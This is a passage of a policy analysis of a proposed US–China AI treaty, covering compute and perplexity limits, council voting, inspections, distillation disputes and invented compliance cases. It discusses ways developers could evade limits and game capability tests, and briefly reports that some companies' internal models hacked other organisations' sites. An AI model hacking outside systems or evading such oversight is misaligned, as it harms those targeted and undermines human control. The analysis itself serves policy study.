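Scaffolding is mostly outside these controls. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, "such as prompting". The draft acknowledges that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. It would have the staff watch for such improvements and tighten the thresholds in response. Tighter thresholds would restrict new models, but the old model and the new prompting method would still be available.

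The draft's ban on some AI research complicates this. Its commentary includes advances in inference algorithms among the research that the agreement must stop. A company might therefore be free to use a clever arrangement of prompts and tools but forbidden to study how to improve it. The staff would have to distinguish the two, even though engineers who build scaffolding do both every day.

### Measuring what the model can do

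On 30 November 2026, two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a more direct way to limit capability. AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

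Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the tester looks up the probability it gave the token that did. Suppose these probabilities were 1/2 for one token and 1/8 for the next. Their geometric mean is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

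Perplexity captures improvements that a FLOP count misses. If a better algorithm lets a developer train a stronger model with the same number of FLOPs, the perplexity should fall. A tester can also measure a distilled model's perplexity without knowing anything about the model it was distilled from.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near its perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model in ways the limit does not measure.

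A company might also game the test. On most benchmarks, developers are tempted to make their models look stronger, but here a company would want its model to look weaker. It could, for example, leave text that resembles the test out of the training data. A neutral tester with a secret and varied set of texts would make this harder, but somebody would have to choose the texts and run the test.

Kaplan's objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone. A FLOP count includes reinforcement learning but misses better algorithms, so an agreement that used both measures would cover more than one that used either alone, though neither measure would account for scaffolding.

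### Fixed numbers or discretion

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative language. They cite the 150-kiloton test limit as a precedent, which is awkward because that limit led to years of accusations. A better argument for fixed numbers is that a developer has to know whether a training run is legal before it starts. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP count in advance, and inspectors can compare the estimate with the chips in the building.

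The usual objection to a fixed compute cap is that it goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, three years into an agreement a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

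One proposal would ban the research that makes a threshold outdated. Others would revise the threshold instead. In a proposal described by Scholefield and colleagues, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it might need revising every couple of months. Few treaty bodies have worked that fast. The OPCW's members took 12 years to agree on concentration limits for a few chemicals.

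Discretion deals with some of these problems. An official with the Commission's powers can designate a small distilled model that performs like a large one, or exempt a large model that turns out to be mediocre. But the quality of the evidence for these decisions is a problem. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the prompts in a test can significantly alter a model's score, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can yet certify a model as safe. They also describe an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well is not necessarily dangerous.

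When evidence is weak, rules can decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. The EU puts it on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and some treaty proposals would require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. This works best when the official who decides is independent of the developer. The European Commission is independent of the companies it regulates, and a court can correct its decisions. But in an agreement between the United States and China, each government would suspect that a ruling against its own companies was made for the other's benefit.

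Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval. The Director-General could therefore respond to a dangerous new technique within hours, without forcing either government to accept a permanent rule it disliked.

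But a government that wanted the looser rule would only have to wait a month for the old cap to return. That cap would allow more capable models every year, so deadlock would favour whichever side wanted to build them. The negotiators could reverse this by having the cap fall automatically, say by a factor of three each year, unless the council agreed to keep it. A government that wanted larger training runs would then have to persuade the other to allow them. If the ban on research worked, though, an automatic reduction would tighten the limit needlessly, and the council would need reliable evidence about the pace of progress to know whether the ban was working.

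## Proposed AI treaty bodies and the US–China channel, 2025–2026

Under the MIRI draft, the council that could block a new compute threshold would also hear accusations of cheating. Its first two members would be the United States and China, the governments most likely to accuse each other. The draft has tight deadlines and severe penalties, but either government could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. No such council exists, and the channel that Washington and Beijing began setting up in 2026 is only for discussing risks and reporting incidents.

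### How a complaint would proceed

Any party to the agreement could raise an ambiguous situation or a possible breach. It would notify the accused government, the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time, and the steps would then be as follows:

1. The accused government acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours.
2. It explains itself within five days.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for help and request a challenge inspection.
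4. The Council can have its technical staff gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can include sabotage and air strikes.

Scher and colleagues borrowed the request for an explanation from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but cut the time for a reply from ten days to five because digital developments spread quickly. They think even five days may be too long. A hidden cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, using 16-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so the run could finish before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint.

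The Council itself has no deadline for a decision. The OPCW's council also has none, and was still considering Sudan's answer about 17 months after receiving it.

Under one clause, the parties would assume that a developer that exceeded the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would not have to prove intent, which is often the hardest part of a chemical weapons case.

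### A council of two

The Council could approve an inspection only by consensus. The same rule covers all its "proactive" decisions, which presumably include finding a violation. The draft does not bar an accused member from voting on its own case. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", but it is hard to see how the Council could be neutral in a dispute between its only two members. Despite its name, the Council would be a consultative commission with a technical staff.

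If the Council called for an inspection, the inspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours, compared with up to 120 hours under the chemical weapons procedure. Until then, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This should stop anyone from driving off with a rack of chips, but it would not stop an engineer inside from deleting a model.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. An AI inspection would need every member's approval, including that of the accused.

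The drafters could not simply copy the older rule, because excluding the accuser and the accused from a two-member council would leave nobody to vote. They could instead have let an inspection go ahead unless both members voted to stop it. The draft already guards against harassment by limiting challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one party's territory. That limit is useful when a government cannot refuse an inspection, but it does little for the United States or China, since the draft lets either refuse any inspection.

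The quota would matter more to other countries, which would have no vote. If the United States and China both suspected a data centre in a third country, they could order an inspection and expect access the next day. But if Britain complained about a Chinese project, China could block the inspection. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have a similar advantage, and other governments might be slow to join an agreement that gave it to only two countries.

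An earlier version of the draft had a conference of all the parties. In the later version, the Council makes the decisions, though other governments can join its discussions by invitation and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve a change. This is a good reason not to have a large conference set thresholds that may have to change within hours, but a weaker reason to leave it out of compliance cases, where a majority could at least have recorded its view of a great power's conduct.

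The paper also compares its Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but an accused state cannot block that board's decisions. The draft allows the Council to expand. Under a consensus rule, however, every new member would also get a veto, so expansion alone would make findings harder to reach.

Deadlock, which helps the accused in a dispute over a past violation, would hold back the developer before a declared training run. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either could refuse or demand changes. If they disagreed about whether a technique was on the approved list, the run would not start.

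This is probably the strongest of the draft's compliance provisions, because many disputes would be about whether to permit a project rather than whether it had violated the agreement. Either government could abuse it, however, by delaying a rival's harmless project for commercial reasons, and it would not address undeclared runs.

### National verification and protective action

Scher and colleagues do not expect either government to entrust its security to the other's vote, so they propose that each check compliance independently. The technical staff would give both governments all their information unfiltered, including monitoring data and inspection results. Each government would add its own intelligence and evidence from whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum.

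For declared facilities, this would improve on the US–Russian treaties, because both governments would have the same file. In the 9M729 dispute, the United States and Russia agreed on very few facts. But the file would contain the least information about secret data centres, which matter most. Evidence about those would come from satellites, intercepts or informants, and the accuser might again be reluctant to show it to the accused.

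A government convinced of a violation could then take protective action. The draft calls for "credible evidence" and, except in emergencies, treats force as a last resort after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The government would publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The other parties would promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate for it.

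The paper argues that governments would act in self-defence whatever a treaty said, and that spelling this out strengthens deterrence and lets the agreement include limits on abuse. The Council would review every protective action, but a government that had bombed a data centre could presumably block a finding that it went too far, just as the owner could have blocked a finding about the data centre.

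The threat is fairly credible against a small country. Against the United States or China, it would mean attacking a nuclear power, so leaders would hesitate, and a government planning to cheat might count on their hesitation. The inspectors' approvals offer a milder form of pressure. If Washington suspected a hidden Chinese project, it could refuse to approve China's declared training runs until Beijing admitted inspectors, and Beijing could do the same. The draft does not list this as a remedy, but Gorbachev gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar partly because the Americans could withhold START, and the approvals would give each side similar leverage.

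Leaving the agreement would also have heavier consequences than leaving the INF Treaty did. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. If it refused, the other countries would return to protective action.

### Smaller proposals

Several 2026 proposals for the actual US–China talks are far less ambitious. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such forums that Washington and Beijing can keep talking if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both see some value in it.

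Participants in the proposed dialogue would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Much of this resembles the routine work of the Standing Consultative Commission, but participants would have no limits to comply with. The definitions could still help a later treaty avoid a dispute like the one over the SS-19, which began because negotiators had never agreed on what a heavy missile was.

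The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings and a regular working group, which could include companies and independent safety groups as well as officials. The group would compare how each country uses testing and restrictions to control the speed of AI development. The two governments would also try to define a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing down.

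Analysts disagree about whether the talks should aim for commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that the former Biden official Chris McGuire wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities, while the analyst Paul Triolo favours a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals expect too much, and would have technical experts share what they know without negotiating.

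| Proposal | Who would take part | What could happen after a suspected breach |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Council of the United States and China, with a technical staff | Explanation, inspection and penalties, if both members agree |
| Godek and Elmgren | Officials and industry representatives in subgroups | Consultation and review after an incident |
| Center for American Progress | Officials, scientists, companies and safety groups | Urgent warning or discussion |
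| MacCarthy and Schonander | Technical experts, with senior officials | Discussion only |

Even the modest proposals need people who understand frontier models and can speak for their governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the United States nor China has an agency with both the expertise and the authority. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the deepest experience of testing frontier models, but it depends on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. China also has no evaluator with clear authority.

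According to the Asia Society analysis, the likely outcome is a mix of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, developed over at least a year or two, rather than a single arms control treaty. Nuclear misuse might be a practical place to start, since the US nuclear weapons agency has been testing Anthropic's models for that risk in a top-secret setting since 2024. The staffing problem is more serious for the MIRI draft, which would need qualified American and Chinese inspectors at every training run above 10²² FLOP.

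### What the two governments have set up

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

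Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, which gave officials a concrete reason to want a way to warn each other.

China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during their eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After the two leaders met in Washington later that week, their governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and another round of talks in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement gave few details. There was no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).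 The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, the public did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Apart from the understanding on military decisions announced after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government seems to have published results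 from the November round.

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages that might lead to their proposed agreement and beyond it. The second stage includes secure communication channels, confidential annual disclosures about the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of very large training runs. There is no public sign that Washington and Beijing have agreed to either the disclosures or the advance notice.

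The arrangement also differs from the early nuclear commissions in who runs it. The Standing Consultative Commission had its own commissioners, and Graybeal came to it from missile and space intelligence. The AI dialogue began as part of trade talks run by finance and commerce officials. Bessent has the president's confidence, which is a considerable advantage, but trade talks are poorly suited to safety complaints because either side may be tempted to drop a complaint in exchange for lower tariffs.

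### The case against signing anything

MacCarthy and Schonander want each government to adopt the safety measures it thinks worthwhile, whether or not the other does the same. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each leader affirmed a policy his country had its own reasons to follow. They would also keep export controls, pressure on China's open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Commitments might follow once the two sides had built some trust.

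This approach has a good chance of keeping the meetings going, because neither side gives anything up, but it also limits what the meetings can achieve. A company that fears losing its lead if it tests for longer gets no assurance from them that its foreign rivals will wait too.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has a stronger objection to formal limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China* cites two treaties that restrained the countries that obeyed them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleship tonnage, but Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. R Street argues that cheating on an AI treaty would be just as hard to detect, because lawful and unlawful research look alike and AI has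 no equivalent of a ship's tonnage to measure.

The biological case is a strong warning against relying on signatures, but that convention has no inspectorate, so it is weak evidence about an agreement with inspectors in the data centres. The naval case supports a different lesson, because Japan left openly. Scher and colleagues cite the naval treaty as a precedent for limits set low enough to force cuts. Their rule that a departing country must give up its chips is meant to prevent the problem Japan caused, but someone would have to enforce it.

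R Street is more convincing about research, because inspectors can find thousands of chips much more easily than they can tell whether a small team is working on a forbidden algorithm. The claim that AI has nothing like tonnage goes too far, since training compute is measurable, though it only partly indicates capability.

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the first session, Bessent gave a simpler reason for rejecting a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress reads this hopefully, as a view that might change if China cooperated.

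### The quarrel over distillation

Washington and Beijing already have the kind of dispute that a compliance body might handle. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the Kimi K3 model, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and Washington threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The Soviets answered American complaints in much the same way in the 1970s.

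On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in a joint advisory. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The documents are strong evidence that distillation is widespread in China.

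Reuters reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Their defense had some merit, because the practice is common and not illegal in itself, and the two governments have no agreement that limits it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of model outputs to build competing products, but those terms are between each company and its customers. "Industrial-scale" therefore describes an amount of distillation on which the governments have never set a limit.

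They also disagree about how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American companies hold the records of who queried their models and how often, but they may be unwilling to show them to China because the details could help future customers avoid detection.

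In a post before the September talks, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, set out what observers took to be China's conditions. Under these, the two countries should separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and the United States should show that any rules apply equally to its own companies. Distillation is hard to classify under the first condition. The Americans raised it in a security advisory, but much of the harm they describe is the loss of a commercial lead. Distillation could become a security matter if a distilled model kept the original's dangerous skills but lost its safeguards.

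The July exchange came before the AI dialogue's first session, and the rest of the argument has mostly consisted of public accusations. The Center for American Progress advises both governments to focus the dialogue on the risk of losing control of AI rather than on distillation and export controls. That may be the right priority, but it leaves the United States with few ways to pursue the complaint apart from sanctions and trade restrictions. The Trump administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, but American technology companies objected, and as of September it had not done so.

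## Would an AI agreement need such a body? Three borderline cases

The American complaint about distillation has made no progress, partly because Washington and Beijing never agreed how much distillation is too much. A limit would help, but governments would still argue about what it covered. The three cases below, including their companies and figures, are invented. They assume that the United States, China and other countries have signed a treaty with the definitions and limits that Scher and colleagues drafted, including the ban on post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, but have not yet decided who settles disputes.

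### Twelve short runs

An American company takes an old 30-billion-parameter model that anyone can download and fine-tunes it on 50 billion tokens of computer code. The run takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the 10²² at which the treaty requires advance approval. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that the treaty leaves unmonitored, can finish it in under a week. The company does twelve such runs and mentions "twelve stages" in a technical report. An official in Beijing multiplies the FLOP for one run by twelve and gets 1.08 × 10²³, eight per cent over the treaty's limit of 10²³.

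The company admits to the twelve runs but says it started each one from a fresh copy of the original model, compared the results and kept the best. In that case, no model received more than 9 × 10²¹ FLOP of extra training. China believes each run continued from where the previous one stopped, so the final model received the extra training from all twelve. The electricity bill can't settle the dispute because it would be the same in both cases.

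Even if China is right about the facts, the text is unclear. Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", but don't say when one process ends and another begins. Engineers often stop a long run because a chip has failed, then restart it from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the parameters. If every stop ended the run, a developer could reset the compute count by stopping on purpose. But if a run never ended, a firm that gave the same model a modest update each year would eventually break the law by accident. The draft also restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". That would cover a company that chose 50 billion tokens for this purpose, but proving the purpose would probably require an email or a witness.

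Checkpoints would settle the factual question. If the parameters at the start of run seven are identical to those at the end of run six, the runs form a chain. An inspector can check this without seeing the parameters, by comparing short digital fingerprints computed from the files. The company could supply false files, so the inspector would also want to repeat a small part of run seven and check whether it reproduces the recorded result. But under the draft, the technical staff can demand checkpoints only for runs above 10²² FLOP, so the company may have lawfully deleted these.

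If the runs do form a chain and the company has not published the model, it can easily remedy the problem by deleting the result of run twelve and going back to run eleven, at 9.9 × 10²² FLOP.

### Training data from a stronger model

A Chinese company fine-tunes a similar model in one declared run on 300 billion tokens. The run uses 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, just over half the limit, and the American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve it. The training data is a set of solved mathematics and programming problems bought from a contractor. The resulting model is far better than any other of its size. An American developer then complains that the solutions were generated by its own best model, which has 500 billion parameters and predates the treaty.

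The contractor says the solutions came from hired experts and some old free models. The American developer says the contractor got them by querying the developer's model through hundreds of accounts. They also disagree about whether the source matters, because good solutions from anyone might have improved the small model just as much.

Generating text is inference, so on a plain reading none of the large model's work counts towards the training run. If it did count, it would add 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3 × 10²³ FLOP and bring the total to about three and a half times the limit. The draft includes "data generation" among the methods the technical staff can regulate, but that doesn't add the compute to the run's total.

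The list of approved techniques might not help either. Suppose the staff had approved "fine-tuning on synthetic data" because a hospital wanted to train a model on made-up patient records. The Chinese company could say it did the same thing. The Americans could answer that nobody meant the entry to cover the outputs of a much stronger model, and somebody would then have to decide how much stronger a model can be before the entry no longer covers its outputs.

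The inspectors already have access to the training data, because a developer must show them all of it, along with the code, before a run above 10²² FLOP. They do not have the American developer's records of what its model wrote, and the developer won't want to show those to a Chinese official. Neutral staff could compare the records with the training data in a secure room. Many exact matches would show where the text came from, but a small number would prove much less, since the contractor could have had another model reword everything.

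The staff could also test whether the source of the disputed solutions mattered. They would train the original small model again, replacing those solutions with others of similar length and subject, and compare the two results. Retraining would take about 15 hours on 1,000 H100s running at half their top speed. Soviet missile tests could not be rerun with one thing changed.

### New software around an old model

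A few programmers in a third country publish free software that runs 200 copies of an old model as a team. Some copies look for security flaws in a computer system, some try to exploit them, and others weed out mistakes. In a standard test, the team breaks into 45 per cent of the target systems, compared with 4 per cent for the model alone. The United States and China both complain to the programmers' government, which replies that its citizens have not trained a model.

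The improvement may come mostly from using 200 times as much computation, in which case clever software isn't the main problem. The programmers may also have reported only their best results. The team keeps a notebook of tricks that worked, so it improves from week to week even though its parameters never change.

Lawyers could argue about this at length. The draft defines AI as "a computational system" that performs tasks requiring, for instance, planning or learning, and the whole team fits that definition. But the draft defines parameters in terms of how information passes through a neural network, and a notebook is not part of one. Its list of restricted research mentions better training methods but not scaffolding, although the commentary would include advances in inference. The parties have also promised not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (superintelligence),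 which a government could read very broadly.

Evidence is easier to get in this case than in the other two. The software is public, so testers can run the old model with and without it, using the same amount of computation each time and targets the programmers have never seen. This would take a few days and would not expose any company's secrets.

Finding a remedy is much harder, because thousands of people may have copied the software by then. Scher and colleagues accept that if a trained model could cause catastrophic harm through inference, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. They also think it is much easier for inspectors to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. The treaty does not cover this case, and investigating the programmers would not change that.

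### What each kind of body would do

A consultative commission would be most useful for the twelve runs. Both countries have companies that fine-tune models, so each government would want a counting rule that its own companies could follow. They might agree to add up all training along one line of descent over twelve months. The Standing Consultative Commission closed the SA-5 radar complaint in less than three months but took more than three further years to finish the agreed statement. The commission probably couldn't resolve the dispute over the purchased data, because it would have no investigators and each delegation would repeat what its own company had said. The two governments might restrict the hacking software quickly because it threatens them both, but they would still have to persuade the country where the programmers live.

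An executive council with more members could vote over the objections of an accused government. That would put a finding on record and perhaps give other countries a reason to impose penalties. The process would be slow. The OPCW's members took about a year to suspend Syria's voting rights after the investigators' first report, and 13 months to add the Novichok agents to a list. Few diplomats could judge for themselves whether a small model had learned from a large one, so they would rely on a staff report, and some would vote with their allies whatever it contained.

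A technical staff could act much sooner if the treaty let it demand files, rule provisionally on what a term covers, and halt a project until the governments reviewed the decision. The draft already lets its staff pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. A research division would answer researchers' questions about what the treaty restricts. With a similar service for counting rules, the American company could have asked beforehand whether its twelve stages counted as one run, and there might have been no dispute.

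The times below are rough guesses based on those precedents and on how long the tests would take.

| Case | Consultative commission | Council that votes | Technical staff with delegated powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve short runs | Settles the complaint in about three months; agrees a general rule in one to three years | Adopts a rule in about a year | Traces the runs and gives a provisional ruling in one to three weeks |
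| Data from a stronger model | Exchanges statements, probably without result | Makes a finding about a year after the complaint, if the staff report is clear | Compares records and retrains the model in one to three months |
| New software | Agrees a restriction in two to six months, if both governments feel threatened | Adopts a restriction in about a year | Confirms the improvement in days and restricts further research at once |

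The last column depends heavily on governments obeying. An order to halt an American product would immediately become a political matter in Washington, even if the reasons for it were technical. Under the draft, either of the two main powers could also prevent an emergency change from lasting beyond its thirty days. The emergency powers would let the staff forbid work on a better version of the hacking software, but not the use of the existing version. The staff would need a further power to keep the existing version off the chips in monitored data centres.

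### Evidence that belongs to companies

The Soviet government owned its missiles and could open a silo whenever it chose, but in the cases of the twelve runs and the purchased data, private companies hold the relevant files. Inspectors have dealt with private owners before. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass laws making chemical firms declare their plants and admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that two resident government inspectors work at every American commercial nuclear power plant, and that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals without an inspector present. However, these American inspectors do not work for a rival country's government.

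Anthropic has provided the best recent evidence of what an AI company will disclose. From August to October 2026 it let METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, study how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. A treaty inspector would want much the same data as METR received. That data included the compute used for each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's description, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

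METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers must take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

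A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that reasons not to publish something do not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to use a subpoena.

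Byrne's distinction is useful to treaty drafters because a compliance body can do its job without publishing anybody's training methods. But under the draft, the technical staff would pass everything they learned to the US and Chinese governments. A company that won't show its data to a British parliamentary committee is very unlikely to accept sending it to the Chinese government, which has its own AI companies to help. Chinese companies would be just as reluctant to send theirs to the US government.

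A narrower arrangement seems more workable. The staff would read the raw files on the company's premises, and the governments would receive only the answers to questions they had agreed on beforehand, such as whether run seven began where run six ended. The staff would also have to disclose, as METR did, when an answer rested on evidence that the governments could not see. START inspectors accepted something similar when they "indirectly confirmed" the number of warheads under a cover. The draft already forbids inspectors to take data out of a training facility. The drawback is that each government would have to trust the staff more than Scher and colleagues expect it to.

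METR's access also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company could decline individual requests, and that METR worked from records and interviews and neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to. Bot Mutiny adds that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR was right to be open about this, but a treaty body would need a legal right of entry, its own budget and rules about job offers from the firms it inspects.

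Better access does not always produce agreement, either. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, the company thought it plausible that the speed-up was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

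Members of METR's team disagreed about whether the rate of progress had doubled. Their main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the old rate, but other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a treaty had capped progress at twice the historical rate, honest experts with the same files would have disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken it. Adding up the FLOP in twelve training runs is simple by comparison, which is a good reason to keep FLOP limits despite what they miss.

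### Slow meetings and irreversible mistakes

METR published its verdict on the July models sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. In a review published that May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Three or four months is respectable for careful outside work, but the twelve short runs would take only eleven weeks on a small cluster, so such a review might not begin until they had finished. A commission that met every six months could miss the whole series. A special session on START's timetable, which gave governments about 40 days from the request to the end of the session, could at least have interrupted it.

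If METR is right about the doubling, a body meeting every six months in 2026 would have about as much new progress on well-specified tasks to deal with at each session as one meeting yearly would have had in 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as three. A treaty that stopped most large training should slow progress, so the body would need to act quickly mainly on whatever the treaty failed to cover, such as the hacking software.

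A late finding still leaves something to do about a missile, because its owner can dismantle it. After a company publishes a model's parameters, nobody can get all the copies back. This argues for letting the staff halt a release first and hold the argument afterwards. A halt makes sense when

chance of a violation × harm that the halt would prevent > cost of the delay.

Suppose a two-week halt costs a company $20 million, and releasing an illegal model would do $10 billion of damage. The halt is worthwhile if the chance that the model is illegal and would do that damage is greater than one in 500.

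This calculation would justify stopping nearly anything, and a rival government could exploit that. The treaty would have to restrict the power, for instance to one two-week halt per project, and only when a company was about to publish a model or give it away. The Chemical Weapons Convention can make a government that abuses its right to an inspection pay some of the cost, and an AI treaty could do the same for groundless halts. A company that keeps its model on its own servers poses less of a problem, because it can withdraw the model later. The American company in the first example could probably keep selling its product while the staff examined the checkpoints.

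### Stricter rules and wider margins

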